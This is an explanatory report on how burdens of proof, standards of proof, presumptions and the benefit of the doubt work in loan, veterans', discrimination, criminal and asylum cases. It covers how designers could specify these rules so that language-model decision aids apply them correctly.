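# Teaching AI decision aids to apply burdens of proof and the benefit of the doubt

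## What burdens, standards and presumptions tell a decision-maker to do

Burdens of proof, standards of proof and presumptions are legal rules for deciding cases when some facts remain uncertain. They determine which side must prove a fact, how strong the proof must be, and who loses if it falls short. Courts apply them, as do tribunals and officials who rule on tax, benefits or asylum. Some of these decision-makers can now use software built on language models to summarise a case file or suggest an outcome. That software might follow these rules, or it might just pick whichever account seems more likely.

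### A loan with no receipt

Suppose a woman lent a friend 1,000 euros. He agrees that he borrowed the money but says he repaid it in cash one evening at her flat. She says he never did. There is no receipt and no other witness, and both seem honest. After hearing them, the judge cannot tell who is right.

When the evidence doesn't settle whether a borrower repaid a loan, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If the borrower has to prove that he repaid, he loses and must pay, perhaps for the second time. If the lender has to prove that he didn't, she loses and can't recover the money.

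In *Jasodra v Fiji Sugar Corporation Ltd* (1979), a Supreme Court of Fiji case, a sugar company admitted it had owed a cane grower $974 but said it had paid her in cash on 24 December 1975. She denied it. The company produced a voucher signed by two of its own officers but without her signature or thumb mark, and called four employees, none of whom could say they had seen her take the money. The magistrate could not decide whether she had received it. He held that she had to prove she had not, and dismissed her claim. On appeal, Judge Kermode reviewed the same evidence and also found it doubtful, but he held that the company had to prove payment and awarded her the full sum.

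The company carries this burden even though the grower was the one suing and alleging non-payment. The High Court of Australia explained why in *Young v. Queensland Trustees Limited* (1956). Gertrude Halley's executors sued Frank Young over ten loans totalling more than £11,000. He admitted the loans but said he had repaid them all before she died. The court held that money lent and repayable on request creates a debt at once, and that whoever relies on repayment to end the debt has to prove it. It rejected the reasoning of a 1928 ruling from the state of Victoria, on which Young's side relied, that an unpaid loan is a broken contract and the lender must prove the breach, like anyone else who complains of one.

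Article 1353 of the French Civil Code reaches the same result in two sentences. In the French Ministry of Justice's translation, a person who claims performance of an obligation must prove the obligation, and a person who claims to be free of it must prove payment or whatever else ended it. So the burden of proof is assigned fact by fact. If our borrower had denied ever taking the 1,000 euros, the lender would have had to prove the loan.

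### The terms, applied to the loan

"Burden of proof" covers two separate duties, as the New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* explains. One is the burden of production, the duty to put forward enough evidence for a court to consider an issue. A borrower who writes "I repaid" in his defence but offers no testimony or documents has not met this burden, though he would meet it by testifying that he handed over the cash on a certain evening.

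The burden of persuasion determines which side loses on a fact that is unproven, meaning that the evidence shows it neither true nor false to the required standard. The borrower carries this burden for the repayment of the 1,000 euros, which is unproven, so the lender wins. If the judge had come to a firm view either way, the burden would have played no part. Kermode quotes Lord Denning as saying that the burden matters only when the evidence is so evenly balanced that the court cannot reach a conclusion. The evidence is a tie when it supports neither side's account better than the other's.

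The standard of proof is how strongly a party must prove a fact. Civil courts usually require the balance of probabilities (Americans say preponderance of the evidence), or more likely than not. Criminal courts require the prosecution to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard. Both standards can apply to the same loan. Suppose a neighbour testifies that he saw the borrower arrive with an envelope, and the judge now thinks the borrower probably repaid. The borrower wins the civil case. If a prosecutor then charges the lender with fraud for demanding money she knew had been repaid, the prosecutor must also prove the repayment, but this time beyond reasonable doubt. On the same testimony, the lender may be acquitted.

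Under a rebuttable presumption, once a party shows one fact (the basic fact), the decision-maker must accept another (the presumed fact) unless the other side answers it. Suppose a borrower who signed an IOU shows that the lender gave the original back to him. California's Evidence Code, as it appears in Justia's *2010 California Code* (2010), presumes payment if the creditor has delivered the document to the debtor, and non-payment if the creditor still holds it. French law has a similar rule for an original signed document that the creditor returns voluntarily. Although nobody in court saw any money change hands, the judge must find that the loan was repaid unless the lender has an answer, for example that she returned the IOU because the borrower promised a bank transfer that never came. The strength of the answer required varies. The two Californian presumptions about IOUs affect only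 the burden of producing evidence, while others in the code require the other side to prove that the presumed fact is false.

The benefit of the doubt is a rule that resolves remaining doubt about a fact in favour of a named person once stated conditions hold. The best-known version is criminal law's *in dubio pro reo*, which gives the accused the benefit of the doubt; asylum guidance has another. Modern borrowers don't ordinarily get the benefit of the doubt, but Roman borrowers may have. In *Noctes Atticae* (1927 translation), the Roman writer Aulus Gellius quotes the statesman Cato as reporting an ancestral custom that if there were no witnesses to a transaction and the two men were equally good or equally bad, the judge should believe the man the claim was made against. With the evidence tied, the borrower of the 1,000 euros would keep the money under that custom but have to pay under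 the Australian rule.

### Why a court cannot answer "I don't know"

Gellius looked into Cato's custom because he had been unable to decide a case about a loan. As a young judge in second-century Rome, he heard a man of spotless reputation claim that a notorious liar owed him money he had lent. The claimant had no documents or witnesses. Gellius's advisers, practising advocates, told him that the claim had to fail because nobody had proved the loan in any of the usual ways. His friend the philosopher Favorinus told him to follow Cato and believe the better man, since the two were not equal. Gellius thought it presumptuous to condemn someone on character instead of evidence, but he could not bring himself to rule for the liar either. He swore an oath that the matter was not clear to him, which released him from deciding.

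Judges no longer have that option. The article *Non Liquet* (2016), whose title is Latin for "it is not clear", describes the modern position, which is that a judge must either allow the claim or reject it. The rule makes sense because a refusal to rule in our dispute would decide the case for the borrower without anyone having to defend the decision. The lender would go home without her money, just as she would if she lost.

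A court needs a rule for deciding a case when it does not know whether a fact is true. Lord Hoffmann described the rule in the House of Lords' *In re B (Children)* (2008), a child-protection case. Where a legal rule requires a fact to be proved, he said, "There is no room for a finding that it might have happened." The law gives the fact a value of either 0 or 1. If the party with the burden of proof fails to discharge it, the value is 0 and the court treats the fact as not having happened.

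The word "treats" matters because the judge who orders our borrower to pay has not found that he is lying, or even that he never repaid. Kermode was sure that somebody had collected the $974, but he held only that the company had not proved that the grower collected it.

A burden of proof reflects a choice about who bears the risk of not knowing. Ordinarily, a person who wants the court to act must satisfy the court that it should, according to *Cross on Evidence*, the textbook Kermode cites. The textbook also quotes the American scholar Wigmore, who wrote that there are specific rules for specific classes of case, based on expedience and fairness. With a loan, for example, the person paying can easily ask for a receipt, which Kermode called the simple and effective method that the company should have used. The lender has no comparable way to document that a payment never took place.

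### When the likelier story loses

In many civil cases, burdens, standards and presumptions make no difference to the result. A judge who applies the balance of probabilities and forms a clear view about the repayment will usually reach the same result as someone who just asks which story is likelier. The results differ in a minority of cases, so a decision aid that always picks the likelier story could look sound for a long time before anybody noticed its mistakes.

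The likelier account does not always determine the decision. One reason is that the threshold may not be one half. In the fraud prosecution, the court may think it fairly likely that the lender was repaid and lied about it, and still have to acquit. (Whether any number captures "beyond reasonable doubt" is a separate question.) Another reason is that the two accounts may be equally likely. Someone who insists on naming a likelier one will be guessing, and may favor the lender one day and the borrower the next, whereas the burden of persuasion makes the same party lose every tie. A presumption can also determine the decision. The judge may privately doubt that the borrower with the IOU ever paid anything, but must treat the debt as repaid if the lender offers no evidence to the contrary.

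General knowledge can favor one party when the burden of proof requires a ruling for the other. Suppose, for illustration, that nineteen in twenty loans between friends are repaid. A forecaster who knew only this would predict that the borrower had repaid, but a court that heard no evidence would have to rule against him because he carries the burden of proving repayment. Under an old test that Kermode applies, the burden falls on the party who would lose if neither gave any evidence.

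The sugar company reasoned somewhat like the forecaster. It proved how its cash pay-outs normally worked, and argued that the system made it virtually impossible for the wrong person to collect. Kermode wanted evidence that this grower had received this envelope. He noted that there were two growers named Jasodra at the time, and that the company had not called the other one to testify that she hadn't taken the money.

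### Which question a language model answers

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A decision aid is a system that summarises a case, assesses it or proposes an outcome for the person who decides it. The decision aids in this report are usually built on language models. Given the loan file, a decision aid might set out the two accounts and draft a paragraph on whether the borrower repaid.

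There is reason to expect that paragraph to drift towards what is likely. Text about human affairs contains many regularities: friends mostly pay each other back, company payrolls mostly work, and people with a history of fraud mostly aren't telling the truth this time either. A model that has learned these patterns is in the forecaster's position. The task of predicting text does not itself separate what usually happens with loans from what the file shows about this loan. Instructing the model to separate the two may or may not work.

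Training on past outcomes has a different flaw. Frank Young lost because the trial judge disbelieved him, and the sugar company lost because nobody could tell what the truth was, but a table of results would record both cases as judgment for the creditor. A system trained on such a table could learn how often creditors win and which features go with winning, but not the difference between a fact that a court found false and one that it found unproven. It would also learn whatever burden the courts in the table had applied. If it were trained on Victorian loan cases from the 1930s, it would learn from a rule that the High Court later called erroneous.

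Judges sometimes use the language of criminal trials in civil cases. The Fijian magistrate asked whether the company had cast "reasonable doubt" on the grower's claim, as if the company were defending a criminal charge. Kermode named the preponderance of the evidence as the proper test, but later wrote in the same judgment that there was "a reasonable doubt" whether the company had paid her.

All this is only grounds for suspicion. The training text also contains statutes, textbooks and judgments that explain the burden of proof quite clearly, and current models can explain it too. But a model that can explain a rule may not apply it well, and some models lean towards guilt when given criminal cases.

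Linna and Linna (2025), in *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, include the burden of proof among the things a system must handle before judges could rely on its reasoning. They asked what an impartial judge's job demands, including picking the right law, reading precedents, interpreting words like "reasonable", and dealing with facts that nobody can establish, but did not test any models. They say that a system should mark an issue "unproven" and apply the burden rules when the evidence is insufficient, and that deciding the issue anyway would "fundamentally undermine procedural justice". They see the burden of proof as a way of managing uncertainty, so whoever applies it must first know how uncertain they are. They argue that language models judge this badly and often express high confidence in wrong answers. That claim is about models from 2025 and earlier, so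 it needs checking again with each new generation.

One remedy they discuss is to have the system flag a matter as "unproven" when the model assigns low probabilities to its own output. They concede that this works less well as answers get longer and that it can bring out biases in the training data. It also seems to measure the model's confidence in its answer rather than the strength of the evidence. A model could be entirely confident, and right, that the evidence about the 1,000 euros is evenly balanced, and the system would then fail to flag the matter. The model could also be unsure merely because somebody translated a witness statement badly, and the system would flag the matter for that reason alone.

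The tests Linna and Linna suggest are more useful. A tester could leave necessary facts out of a case and see whether the system refrains from speculating, or change the standard of proof and see whether the system treats the case differently. But on their scoring a system does well if it either declines to answer or returns "unproven", and the difference matters to a court. Declining leaves the case undecided, as Gellius did, while a finding of "unproven" is a step towards a decision, though someone still has to apply the burden and name the loser. Elsewhere in the paper they set out a stricter and better design duty, which requires the system to be able to report that a fact remains unproven and then apply the burden rules of the relevant legal order, "rather than silently assuming a factual conclusion".

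Designers would begin with one narrow field, such as small consumer claims, and write down its burdens and standards. This takes some work because burden rules are often unwritten, differ between countries and areas of law, and have exceptions for weaker parties and for facts that are hard to disprove. For a disputed loan, the rule might be that the borrower must prove repayment on the balance of probabilities, that an IOU returned to him counts as repayment unless the lender rebuts it, and that the lender wins if the point stays unproven. The designers would then build the system, choosing whether the model applies the rule itself or only reports what the evidence shows and leaves the rule to a person or an ordinary program. They would test it, for instance by giving it the same file with the burden first on the borrower and then on the lender, to see whether the result changes when it should.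 If it doesn't, they would have to correct the system without teaching it to favour the other side. Finally, they would run it on real cases, where files have pages missing and a busy official may sign whatever the draft proposes.

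## Writing down presumptions, shifted burdens and tie rules

A rule that a returned IOU counts as repayment "unless the lender rebuts it" doesn't specify how much the lender must show or what happens once she has shown it. The judge might go back to weighing the evidence with the borrower still losing a tie, or the lender might now lose it. A judge would look up the answers, but a language model given only that sentence may choose one reading without saying so, then choose the other in the next case.

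A specification is the same rule with an entry for each of these questions. Here is one for the IOU, using the Californian presumption, which affects only the burden of producing evidence.

| Field | Entry for the returned IOU |
|---|---|
| Fact in issue | Whether the borrower repaid the 1,000 euros |
| Burden of persuasion | The borrower, who loses if repayment stays unproven |
| Burden of production | The borrower at first; the lender once the presumption applies |
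| Standard of proof | Balance of probabilities |
| What triggers the presumption | Proof that the lender gave the original IOU back to him |
| What rebuts it | Evidence from which a judge could find that he did not repay |
| What happens after rebuttal | The presumption ends, the judge weighs everything (including the returned IOU), and the borrower loses a tie |

Each sheet covers one fact, so whether the borrower ever took the money needs its own sheet. The sheet should also give the legal source and its date.

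The rows of such a sheet predict who should win, so a designer can check whether a system's results follow the rule. The borrower should win if he shows that he got the IOU back and the lender offers no evidence. If the lender does give evidence and the judge can't decide, the lender should win.

### The veterans' rule: nearly equal is enough

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) compensates people for disabilities that military service caused or aggravated. Claims have no time limit, so the evidence can be old and patchy. Section 5107(b) of the federal statute, in govinfo's *Title 38—Veterans' Benefits*, requires the department to consider all the evidence on file, from both doctors and laypeople. When it finds "an approximate balance of positive and negative evidence" on any material issue, it must give the claimant the benefit of the doubt.

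In *Lynch v. McDonough* (2021), the Federal Circuit considered how close to balanced the evidence must be for a veteran to get the benefit of the doubt. Joe Lynch, a former Marine, wanted a disability rating above 30% for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). His private examiners described worse symptoms than the department's examiners did, and the department's appeals board held that the preponderance of the evidence was against him. Lynch argued that evidence can lean one way and still be nearly balanced. The judges agreed that nearly equal evidence is enough. They also dropped the phrase "preponderance of the evidence", because other cases link it to an exact balance, which could suggest that the slightest tilt defeats the claimant. The rule now stops applying only when the evidence "persuasively favors one side or the other". Lynch still lost because the board had been persuaded that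 the evidence was against him.

So a veteran whose evidence is slightly weaker can still win, though the court didn't define "nearly" with a number. A decision aid will get that case wrong if it picks the more likely account or helps claimants only when the evidence is exactly equal.

Three judges dissented in part. They worried that the department could call the evidence persuasive and never disclose that the case had been close, which would leave little for an appeal court to examine. A designer can easily address some of that worry by making the aid record its estimate of how close the evidence is before it states a result.

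The department's regulation, *Reasonable doubt* in the eCFR (the federal government's online code of regulations), adds limits that belong on the sheet. The doubt must be substantial and within the range of probability, not speculative. If the whole record otherwise supports applying the rule, an official can't refuse because he suspects a statement is untrue unless evidence or known facts contradict it. The rule can still apply when service records are missing, particularly for events in combat.

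The regulation's statement that the doctrine is "not a means of reconciling actual conflict or a contradiction" in the evidence is harder to apply. A sensible reading is that when two medical opinions conflict, the official must first try to resolve the conflict by asking which is better founded, and apply the benefit of the doubt only if neither clearly is. Read alone, the statement might exclude every file with two opposed medical opinions, where the rule would seem most useful.

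That reading fits the two steps the US Supreme Court described in *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025). The department first assigns weight to each item of evidence, then compares the two sides. Joshua Bufkin had left the Air Force within months because, he said, his wife threatened suicide if he stayed. He later claimed his service had caused PTSD. One doctor diagnosed it, two found he did not meet the criteria, and a fourth thought he had it but noted that others might disagree. The board found one of the two negative reports especially persuasive. It noted that the doctor who made the diagnosis had not seen Bufkin's records, and it gave no weight to letters from his wife and mother. It then found that the evidence was not in approximate balance.

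Seven justices held that deciding whether the evidence is in approximate balance is mainly factual work. The court that hears veterans' appeals may therefore overturn the department's decision on that point only for clear error, not just because it would have weighed the evidence differently. It still decides legal questions afresh, such as whether the department misunderstood "approximate balance" or gave the benefit of the doubt to the wrong party. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, argued that whether the findings add up to an approximate balance is itself a legal question. In her view, Congress amended the statute in 2002 because the appeals court was deferring too much to the department.

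Under the ruling, weighing evidence is the riskiest part of a decision aid's work. An appeal can correct the error if the aid uses the wrong definition of balance, but if it undervalues a doctor's letter and the official adopts its draft, the veteran has to show clear error, usually in the last court that will look at the facts. There may also be little case law to learn from, because the Supreme Court majority thought that decisions on individual balances would rarely guide later ones.

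Suppose a veteran says that a fall during her service damaged her back. Her doctor attributes the damage to the fall, and the department's examiner attributes it to age. Both have examined her, read the full records and given reasons, and the official finds neither clearly more convincing.

| Field | Entry for the back claim |
|---|---|
| Fact in issue | Whether the fall in service caused the back condition |
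| Burden of production | The veteran must present and support her claim; the department must help her gather evidence |
| Burden of persuasion | The veteran loses if the evidence persuasively favours another cause, but wins a near balance |
| Standard of proof | Evidence for the link at least nearly equal to the evidence against it |
| What triggers the benefit of the doubt | The official has weighed every item and finds the two sides nearly equal |
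| What defeats it | Evidence that persuasively favours age as the cause; mere suspicion is not enough |
| What happens next | Treat the fall as the cause and go on to how disabling the condition is; if the benefit is defeated, refuse the claim on this point |

The veteran wins on causation, though nobody has found that the fall probably caused the damage. (This is a tie rule and not a presumption, since no single basic fact sets it off, but the same fields work.)

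One opinion on each side doesn't necessarily make the evidence balanced. If the claimant's doctor had never seen her service records, the official might discount his letter, as the board did with Bufkin's first doctor. If the examiner had skipped those records, the claimant might win without needing the benefit of the doubt. A file with no evidence about the cause presumably doesn't count as balanced, and she would lose for failing to support her claim.

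The date on the sheet matters because the law changed in November 2000. Before then, according to the amendment notes on govinfo, a claimant first had to submit enough evidence for a fair and impartial person to believe that the claim was "well grounded", and the doubt rule expressly did not shift that burden. Congress then replaced the test with a responsibility to "present and support" the claim.

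### Which burden moves in a discrimination case

American courts handle many employment discrimination claims in three steps named after *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). The Supreme Court restated them in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981). In that case, a woman at a state agency had applied to run her division. The agency chose a man, then dismissed her while keeping a male colleague, and she sued for sex discrimination.

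1. The employee proves, on the balance of probabilities, that she was qualified for an available job and that the employer rejected her in circumstances suggesting discrimination. Lawyers call this a prima facie case. It raises a presumption of discrimination, and if the court believes her evidence and the employer stays silent, she wins.
2. The employer must produce evidence of a legitimate reason. It does not have to persuade the court that this was the real reason.
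3. The employee must persuade the court that the employer discriminated against her on purpose. She may do it by showing that the stated reason was a pretext.

Only the burden of production moves, at step two. The burden of persuasion on intentional discrimination stays with the employee from start to finish.

The appeals court in Burdine got this wrong by requiring the agency to prove its reasons and to prove that the people it hired or kept were better qualified. It feared that employers would invent reasons if they only had to state them. The Supreme Court replied that the reason must be clear and reasonably specific, that it must be introduced as evidence and not just in a lawyer's argument, and that employers will normally try to prove it anyway. A decision aid would repeat the appeals court's mistake if it asked at step two whether the employer's explanation was convincing.

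Some courts had also added a requirement that employees from majority groups show "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer was the unusual one that discriminates against the majority. This turned a belief about what usually happens into a heavier burden for particular people, and a language model could easily do the same without being asked. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the requirement in 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026) explains. Justice Thomas also criticised the three steps themselves as hard to apply and without any basis in the statute's text. In January 2026 the Court declined to reconsider them, according to *What To Know As Courts Rethink McDonnell-Douglas* (Adler-Paindiris, Burnette and Shields, 2026).

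### What rebuttal does to a presumption

The American evidence scholars James Bradley Thayer, writing in 1898, and Edmund Morgan, writing in the 1930s, gave their names to two views of what happens when the other side contests a presumption. On Thayer's view, often called the bursting bubble, the presumption vanishes once the other side produces evidence that could support the opposite finding. On Morgan's view, the burden of persuasion shifts, so the other side must prove that the presumed fact is false. Under either view, a party who offers no rebuttal loses the point, according to a textbook chapter on the legal database vLex.

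In the IOU example, the lender testifies that she returned the IOU because the borrower promised a bank transfer that never came. The borrower says he paid in cash. After weighing the returned IOU with the other evidence, the judge can't tell who is right. On Thayer's view, the borrower still has to prove repayment, so the lender gets her 1,000 euros, but on Morgan's view, she has to prove that he didn't repay, so she loses.

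Both views have merit. Lawmakers often create a presumption because one side has better access to the facts, or because they want to protect someone, and it seems odd for the presumption to disappear as soon as the opponent offers an explanation. Thayer's side can answer that a presumption exists to make the opponent give that explanation, and that once the opponent has given it, the party who originally had to prove the claim should still have to prove it.

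The Supreme Court's *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993) shows that the choice can decide a case. A Missouri halfway house demoted and then dismissed Melvin Hicks, a Black shift commander, citing rule violations. The trial judge did not believe that these were the real reasons, because the employer had overlooked, or treated more leniently, violations by Hicks's colleagues that were as serious or worse, and a supervisor had manufactured the final quarrel. But the judge concluded that Hicks had proved only a "crusade to terminate him", and not that it was "racially rather than personally motivated".

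The appeals court held that Hicks had to win, because an employer whose reasons have all been discredited is no better off than one who stayed silent. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the employer had removed the presumption by producing reasons, believable or not, and that Hicks still had to prove a racial motive. The trial judge could infer that motive from the false reasons but did not have to. The majority answered the complaint that this rewards lying by saying that many procedural rules leave a liar better off, at least at first, than a party who does not respond.

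On Morgan's view the halfway house would have had to prove that race was not the motive. Its stated reasons had failed and the judge seems to have been unsure whether the hostility was racial or personal, so it would probably have lost. (The opinion doesn't work through this alternative. If the judge was in fact convinced that the hostility was personal, the employer wins on both views.)

In federal civil cases, Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence mostly follows Thayer's view. Under the current wording, given in Justia's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, the party facing a presumption has "the burden of producing evidence to rebut the presumption", but the burden of persuasion stays with whoever had it originally. A casebook page, Harvard Wiki's *Conflicting Presumptions*, accepts that the rule rejects Morgan's approach but finds it unclear what replaces it. According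 to the legislative history, a judge may tell jurors that they "may presume" a fact if nobody has contradicted it, but only that they "may infer" it if somebody has, though the casebook doubts that jurors know the difference.

Rule 301 also does not apply where a federal statute provides otherwise, and states have their own rules. The Evidence Code, a trial lawyer's online guide, describes how Florida divides rebuttable presumptions into those that affect the burden of producing evidence and those that affect the burden of proof, which can shift the burden of persuasion. California does much the same. Designers should therefore label each presumption separately, because a single default will be wrong for some of them.

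### Defences that the accused must raise

Criminal law allows much less shifting. In England, a man charged with wounding who claims self-defence has only a burden of production, which means he needs some evidence of it to put the question before the jury. His own testimony or a remark by a prosecution witness is enough. The prosecutor must then disprove self-defence beyond reasonable doubt.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, is stricter. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) sets out the two relevant articles. Article 66 requires the Prosecutor to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Article 67(1)(i) protects the accused from "any reversal of the burden of proof or any onus of rebuttal". A presumption of Thayer's kind leaves the burden of persuasion where it was, but a party who stays silent still loses the point. If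 the silent party is the accused, that looks very much like an onus of rebuttal, so designers should not reuse the employment sheet here with only the names changed.

Rule 79 of the court's Rules of Procedure and Evidence does require the defence to notify the Prosecutor before relying on an alibi, or on a ground such as self-defence or duress. But a defence team that gives no notice keeps the right to raise the matter and present evidence on it.

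Dashti applies the same distinction to the newer problem of an accused who objects that a video might be AI-generated. He proposes that the party offering the video first show where it came from. Anyone who wants a closer examination must then give a concrete reason to doubt this particular video, and the judges decide how much checking it needs. He argues that this is compatible with Article 67 because the accused never has to prove that the video is fake. The threshold also has to stay low, since many defence teams can't pay for forensic work. His proposal addresses a dispute that the court had not yet decided.

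A useful check on any such duty is to ask what a party loses by staying silent. An employer who stays silent can lose the whole case, whereas an accused who gives no concrete reason under Dashti's scheme loses only the extra scrutiny, and the Prosecutor must still prove guilt.

For an alibi, the fact in issue is whether the accused was at the scene, and the Prosecutor has the burden of persuasion beyond reasonable doubt. Any evidence that the accused was elsewhere raises the issue, whichever side it comes from. The Prosecutor must then still prove that he was there. The sheet has no entry for an accused who fails to prove his alibi, because he does not have to prove it. If a decision aid writes "the accused has not established his alibi" and concludes that he was at the scene, it has reversed the burden of proof.

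### Common drafting errors

Much of the confusion about civil presumptions comes from imprecise terms, according to vLex's *Key Points*, a summary of the American rules. These mistakes are easy to make when writing a specification:

- Writing that "the burden of proof shifts" without naming the burden. Even the Congressional Research Service, in an otherwise clear account, writes of what it takes to "shift the burden of proof to the employer". A model that takes this literally will ask the employer to prove that it didn't discriminate.
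- Treating a presumption as a piece of evidence. The official comment in the Minnesota Legislature's *Rule 301. Presumptions in General in Civil Actions and Proceedings* calls a presumption a procedural device. If an aid lists "presumption of repayment" beside the witness statements, it counts the returned IOU twice. The opposite mistake is to throw out the basic fact along with the presumption. In Burdine the Supreme Court noted that the evidence which raised the presumption stays in the case.
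- Confusing "may" with "must". After some accidents a court may infer negligence from the way the accident happened, but the vLex chapter stresses that it doesn't have to. An unanswered presumption leaves no such choice.
- Relying on a term that has two meanings. "Reasonable doubt" in the veterans' regulation means a near balance and helps a person claiming money, whereas in a criminal trial it can survive a strong prosecution case. "Prima facie case" can mean a presumption that the other side must answer, or just enough evidence to permit a finding, as a footnote by the Supreme Court in Burdine points out. It is safer to write down the effect.
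- Filling in the rebuttal row for a conclusive presumption. No evidence can answer one, and vLex classes these as substantive rules of law.
- Forgetting that two presumptions can meet in one file. The Harvard Wiki casebook sets the problem of a pilot who vanishes with his plane, leaving his life insurance policy on the dining table in an envelope addressed to his wife. State law presumes that a missing person is alive for seven years, which helps the insurer. It also presumes that people don't kill themselves, which helps the widow. The casebook leaves the ruling to its readers. Separate sheets for whether he is dead and how he died would at least keep an aid from setting one presumption against the other as if they concerned the same fact.

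## Writing down the benefit of the doubt in asylum claims

Asylum officials often have little evidence beyond the applicant's own account. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people who are outside their own country because of a "well-founded fear of being persecuted" over their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Someone who left in a hurry rarely has papers to prove this and can't expect the persecutor to provide them. Asylum guidance therefore gives applicants the benefit of the doubt. This rule has a published list of conditions that an official can check one at a time, whereas the veterans' rule depends mainly on whether the evidence is nearly balanced.

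Suppose a schoolteacher applies for asylum in the week he arrives, after a ten-month journey. He says that police in his home town caught him handing out leaflets for a banned opposition party, held him for nine days and beat him, and that he fled two weeks after they let him go. He has no passport, party card or medical record. On the first form he gives the date of the arrest as 3 March, but at his interview he gives a date about a week later. According to a reliable country report, police in his region detained people carrying the same party's leaflets that spring and still do.

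### What happened, and what would happen on return

The official has to decide whether the police did what the teacher says they did, and whether he would be in danger if he went home. The answers can differ. If the government has since fallen, the teacher may be telling the truth about everything but no longer be at risk. A colleague the police never touched may be at serious risk because they have just found the party's membership list.

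In *Case 198/25*, the EU's top court, the CJEU, listed the credibility of the applicant's account and the plausibility of his fear as separate matters on which a court of first instance can give a binding ruling. A decision aid that returns a single score for the strength of the teacher's claim would hide whether the doubt is about his arrest or his future, and the law treats these doubts differently.

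### Doubt about what happened

The main guidance is UNHCR's *Handbook on Procedures and Criteria for Determining Refugee Status* (1992), which the UN refugee agency first issued in 1979 for government officials. Its starting principle is the ordinary one that the person making a claim has the burden of proof. But in paragraph 196 UNHCR adds that the applicant and the examiner share the duty to find and evaluate the facts, and that the examiner may sometimes have to use every means available to produce evidence for the applicant. To meet this duty, according to UNHCR's shorter *Note on Burden and Standard of Proof in Refugee Claims* (1998), the official should know the conditions in the applicant's country of origin, guide the applicant towards relevant information, and verify what can be verified.

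This shares the work of investigating, but not the burden of persuasion. The teacher still loses if the official can't accept his account and no other rule helps him. The Note is easy to misread on this point because paragraph 5 defines "burden of proof" as the duty to produce evidence, which is only the burden of production. A finding of "no evidence of detention" is therefore incomplete, and a decision aid should also record what the authority did to look for evidence.

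Paragraphs 203 and 204 of UNHCR's Handbook cover the doubt that remains after the search for evidence. Hardly any refugee can prove every part of a case, and if states required it, they would turn most refugees away. The official should therefore give the applicant the benefit of the doubt, but only after the applicant has made a genuine effort to support his story and the official has obtained and checked all available evidence. The official must also be satisfied of the applicant's general credibility, meaning roughly that he is believable on the whole. The applicant's statements must be coherent and plausible, and must not contradict generally known facts.

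Requiring general credibility makes more sense when the official assesses the teacher's story statement by statement than when he judges it as a whole. If he already believed the whole story, the teacher would hardly need the benefit of the doubt, and the condition would look circular. But the teacher may have given a consistent account of his job, his town and his politics, some of which the official can check, while nothing supports or contradicts the beating. The benefit of the doubt then lets the official accept the statement about the beating because the teacher is generally credible. Under paragraph 197, though, an official need not accept an unsupported statement that is inconsistent with the rest of the applicant's account.

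UNHCR is fairly tolerant of mistakes because applicants may be traumatised, may have forgotten details, or may distrust all officials after being mistreated by officials at home. Under paragraph 9 of the Note, minor inconsistencies and vagueness can count in the final assessment of credibility but should not decide it. The Handbook advises a further interview to clear up contradictions, and even an untrue statement is not by itself a reason to refuse a claim. A decision aid that uses a language model to summarise interviews can easily list every mismatch between two transcripts. An official who reads a list of eleven discrepancies may refuse the claim even if none of them is important.

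Missing documents carry a similar risk. Under paragraph 10 of the Note, missing documents should not prevent acceptance of a claim if the applicant's statements fit known facts and his general credibility is good. An aid can easily penalise the teacher twice for having no party card, once because nothing supports his story and again because a real supporter would supposedly have one.

The conditions are also looser for some applicants. UNHCR calls for a lighter burden of proof when mental illness prevents a normal examination, and for more weight on objective circumstances and information from relatives or friends. For an unaccompanied child whose parents' wishes are unclear, it suggests the official may need to apply the benefit of the doubt liberally.

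### How likely persecution has to be

Nobody can prove that the police will arrest the teacher next year. The official can only estimate the risk, which doesn't have to be above 50 percent. An annex to the Note collects the leading decisions, in which courts worded the test slightly differently.

| Case | Test for a well-founded fear |
|---|---|
| *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (US Supreme Court, 1987) | A "reasonable possibility" of persecution |
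| *Sivakumaran* (House of Lords, 1988) | A "reasonable degree of likelihood" |
| *Chan* (High Court of Australia, 1989) | A "real chance" |

In *Cardoza-Fonseca*, Justice Stevens wrote that a person can have a well-founded fear of an event that has less than a 50% chance of happening. The court was distinguishing asylum from another American remedy, then called withholding of deportation, for which an earlier case, *INS v. Stevic*, had required persecution to be more likely than not. An applicant can therefore qualify for asylum but not for withholding, even though the danger is the same. An instruction to "apply US law" does not specify which test a model should use.

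The Law Lords in *Sivakumaran* rejected the more-likely-than-not test because sending someone back by mistake is so serious. The Australian judges endorsed both the British and the American tests but preferred the phrase "a real chance". Justice McHugh excluded far-fetched possibilities, and Justice Dawson wanted something "more than plausible", since an applicant who doesn't know all the facts can have a plausible but unfounded belief that he is in danger.

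It is unclear whether these phrases would ever produce different results. UNHCR groups them under "reasonably possible", and the courts cited one another with approval. A specification should still use the words of the system it serves. A designer who paraphrases "real chance" as "likely" raises the test to a standard that all three courts rejected.

EU legislation long left this threshold open. According to the asylum-law newsletter NEAIS (2026), the EU's Court of Justice held in *Ebilum* on 4 June 2026 that a "well-founded fear" in the EU's 2011 asylum directive means a "reasonable likelihood". The *Quarterly Overview of Asylum Case Law* from the EU's asylum agency (EUAA, 2026) describes the court's position in nearly the same words. A new regulation replaced the directive eight days after the ruling, but it also uses the phrase "well-founded fear", so the ruling probably applies to it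 too.

In Britain, Parliament has since split the standard of proof. Under section 32 of the Nationality and Borders Act 2022, which covers claims made from 28 June 2022, the official must first decide on the balance of probabilities whether the applicant has a characteristic, such as a political opinion, that could cause him to fear persecution, or whether the persecutor believes he has it. The official must also decide, by the same standard, whether he does in fact fear persecution because of it. If the answer to both questions is yes, the official then asks whether there is a reasonable likelihood that he would be persecuted on return and would lack protection. Before the Act, British decision-makers generally applied the lower standard, reasonable likelihood, to all of these questions.

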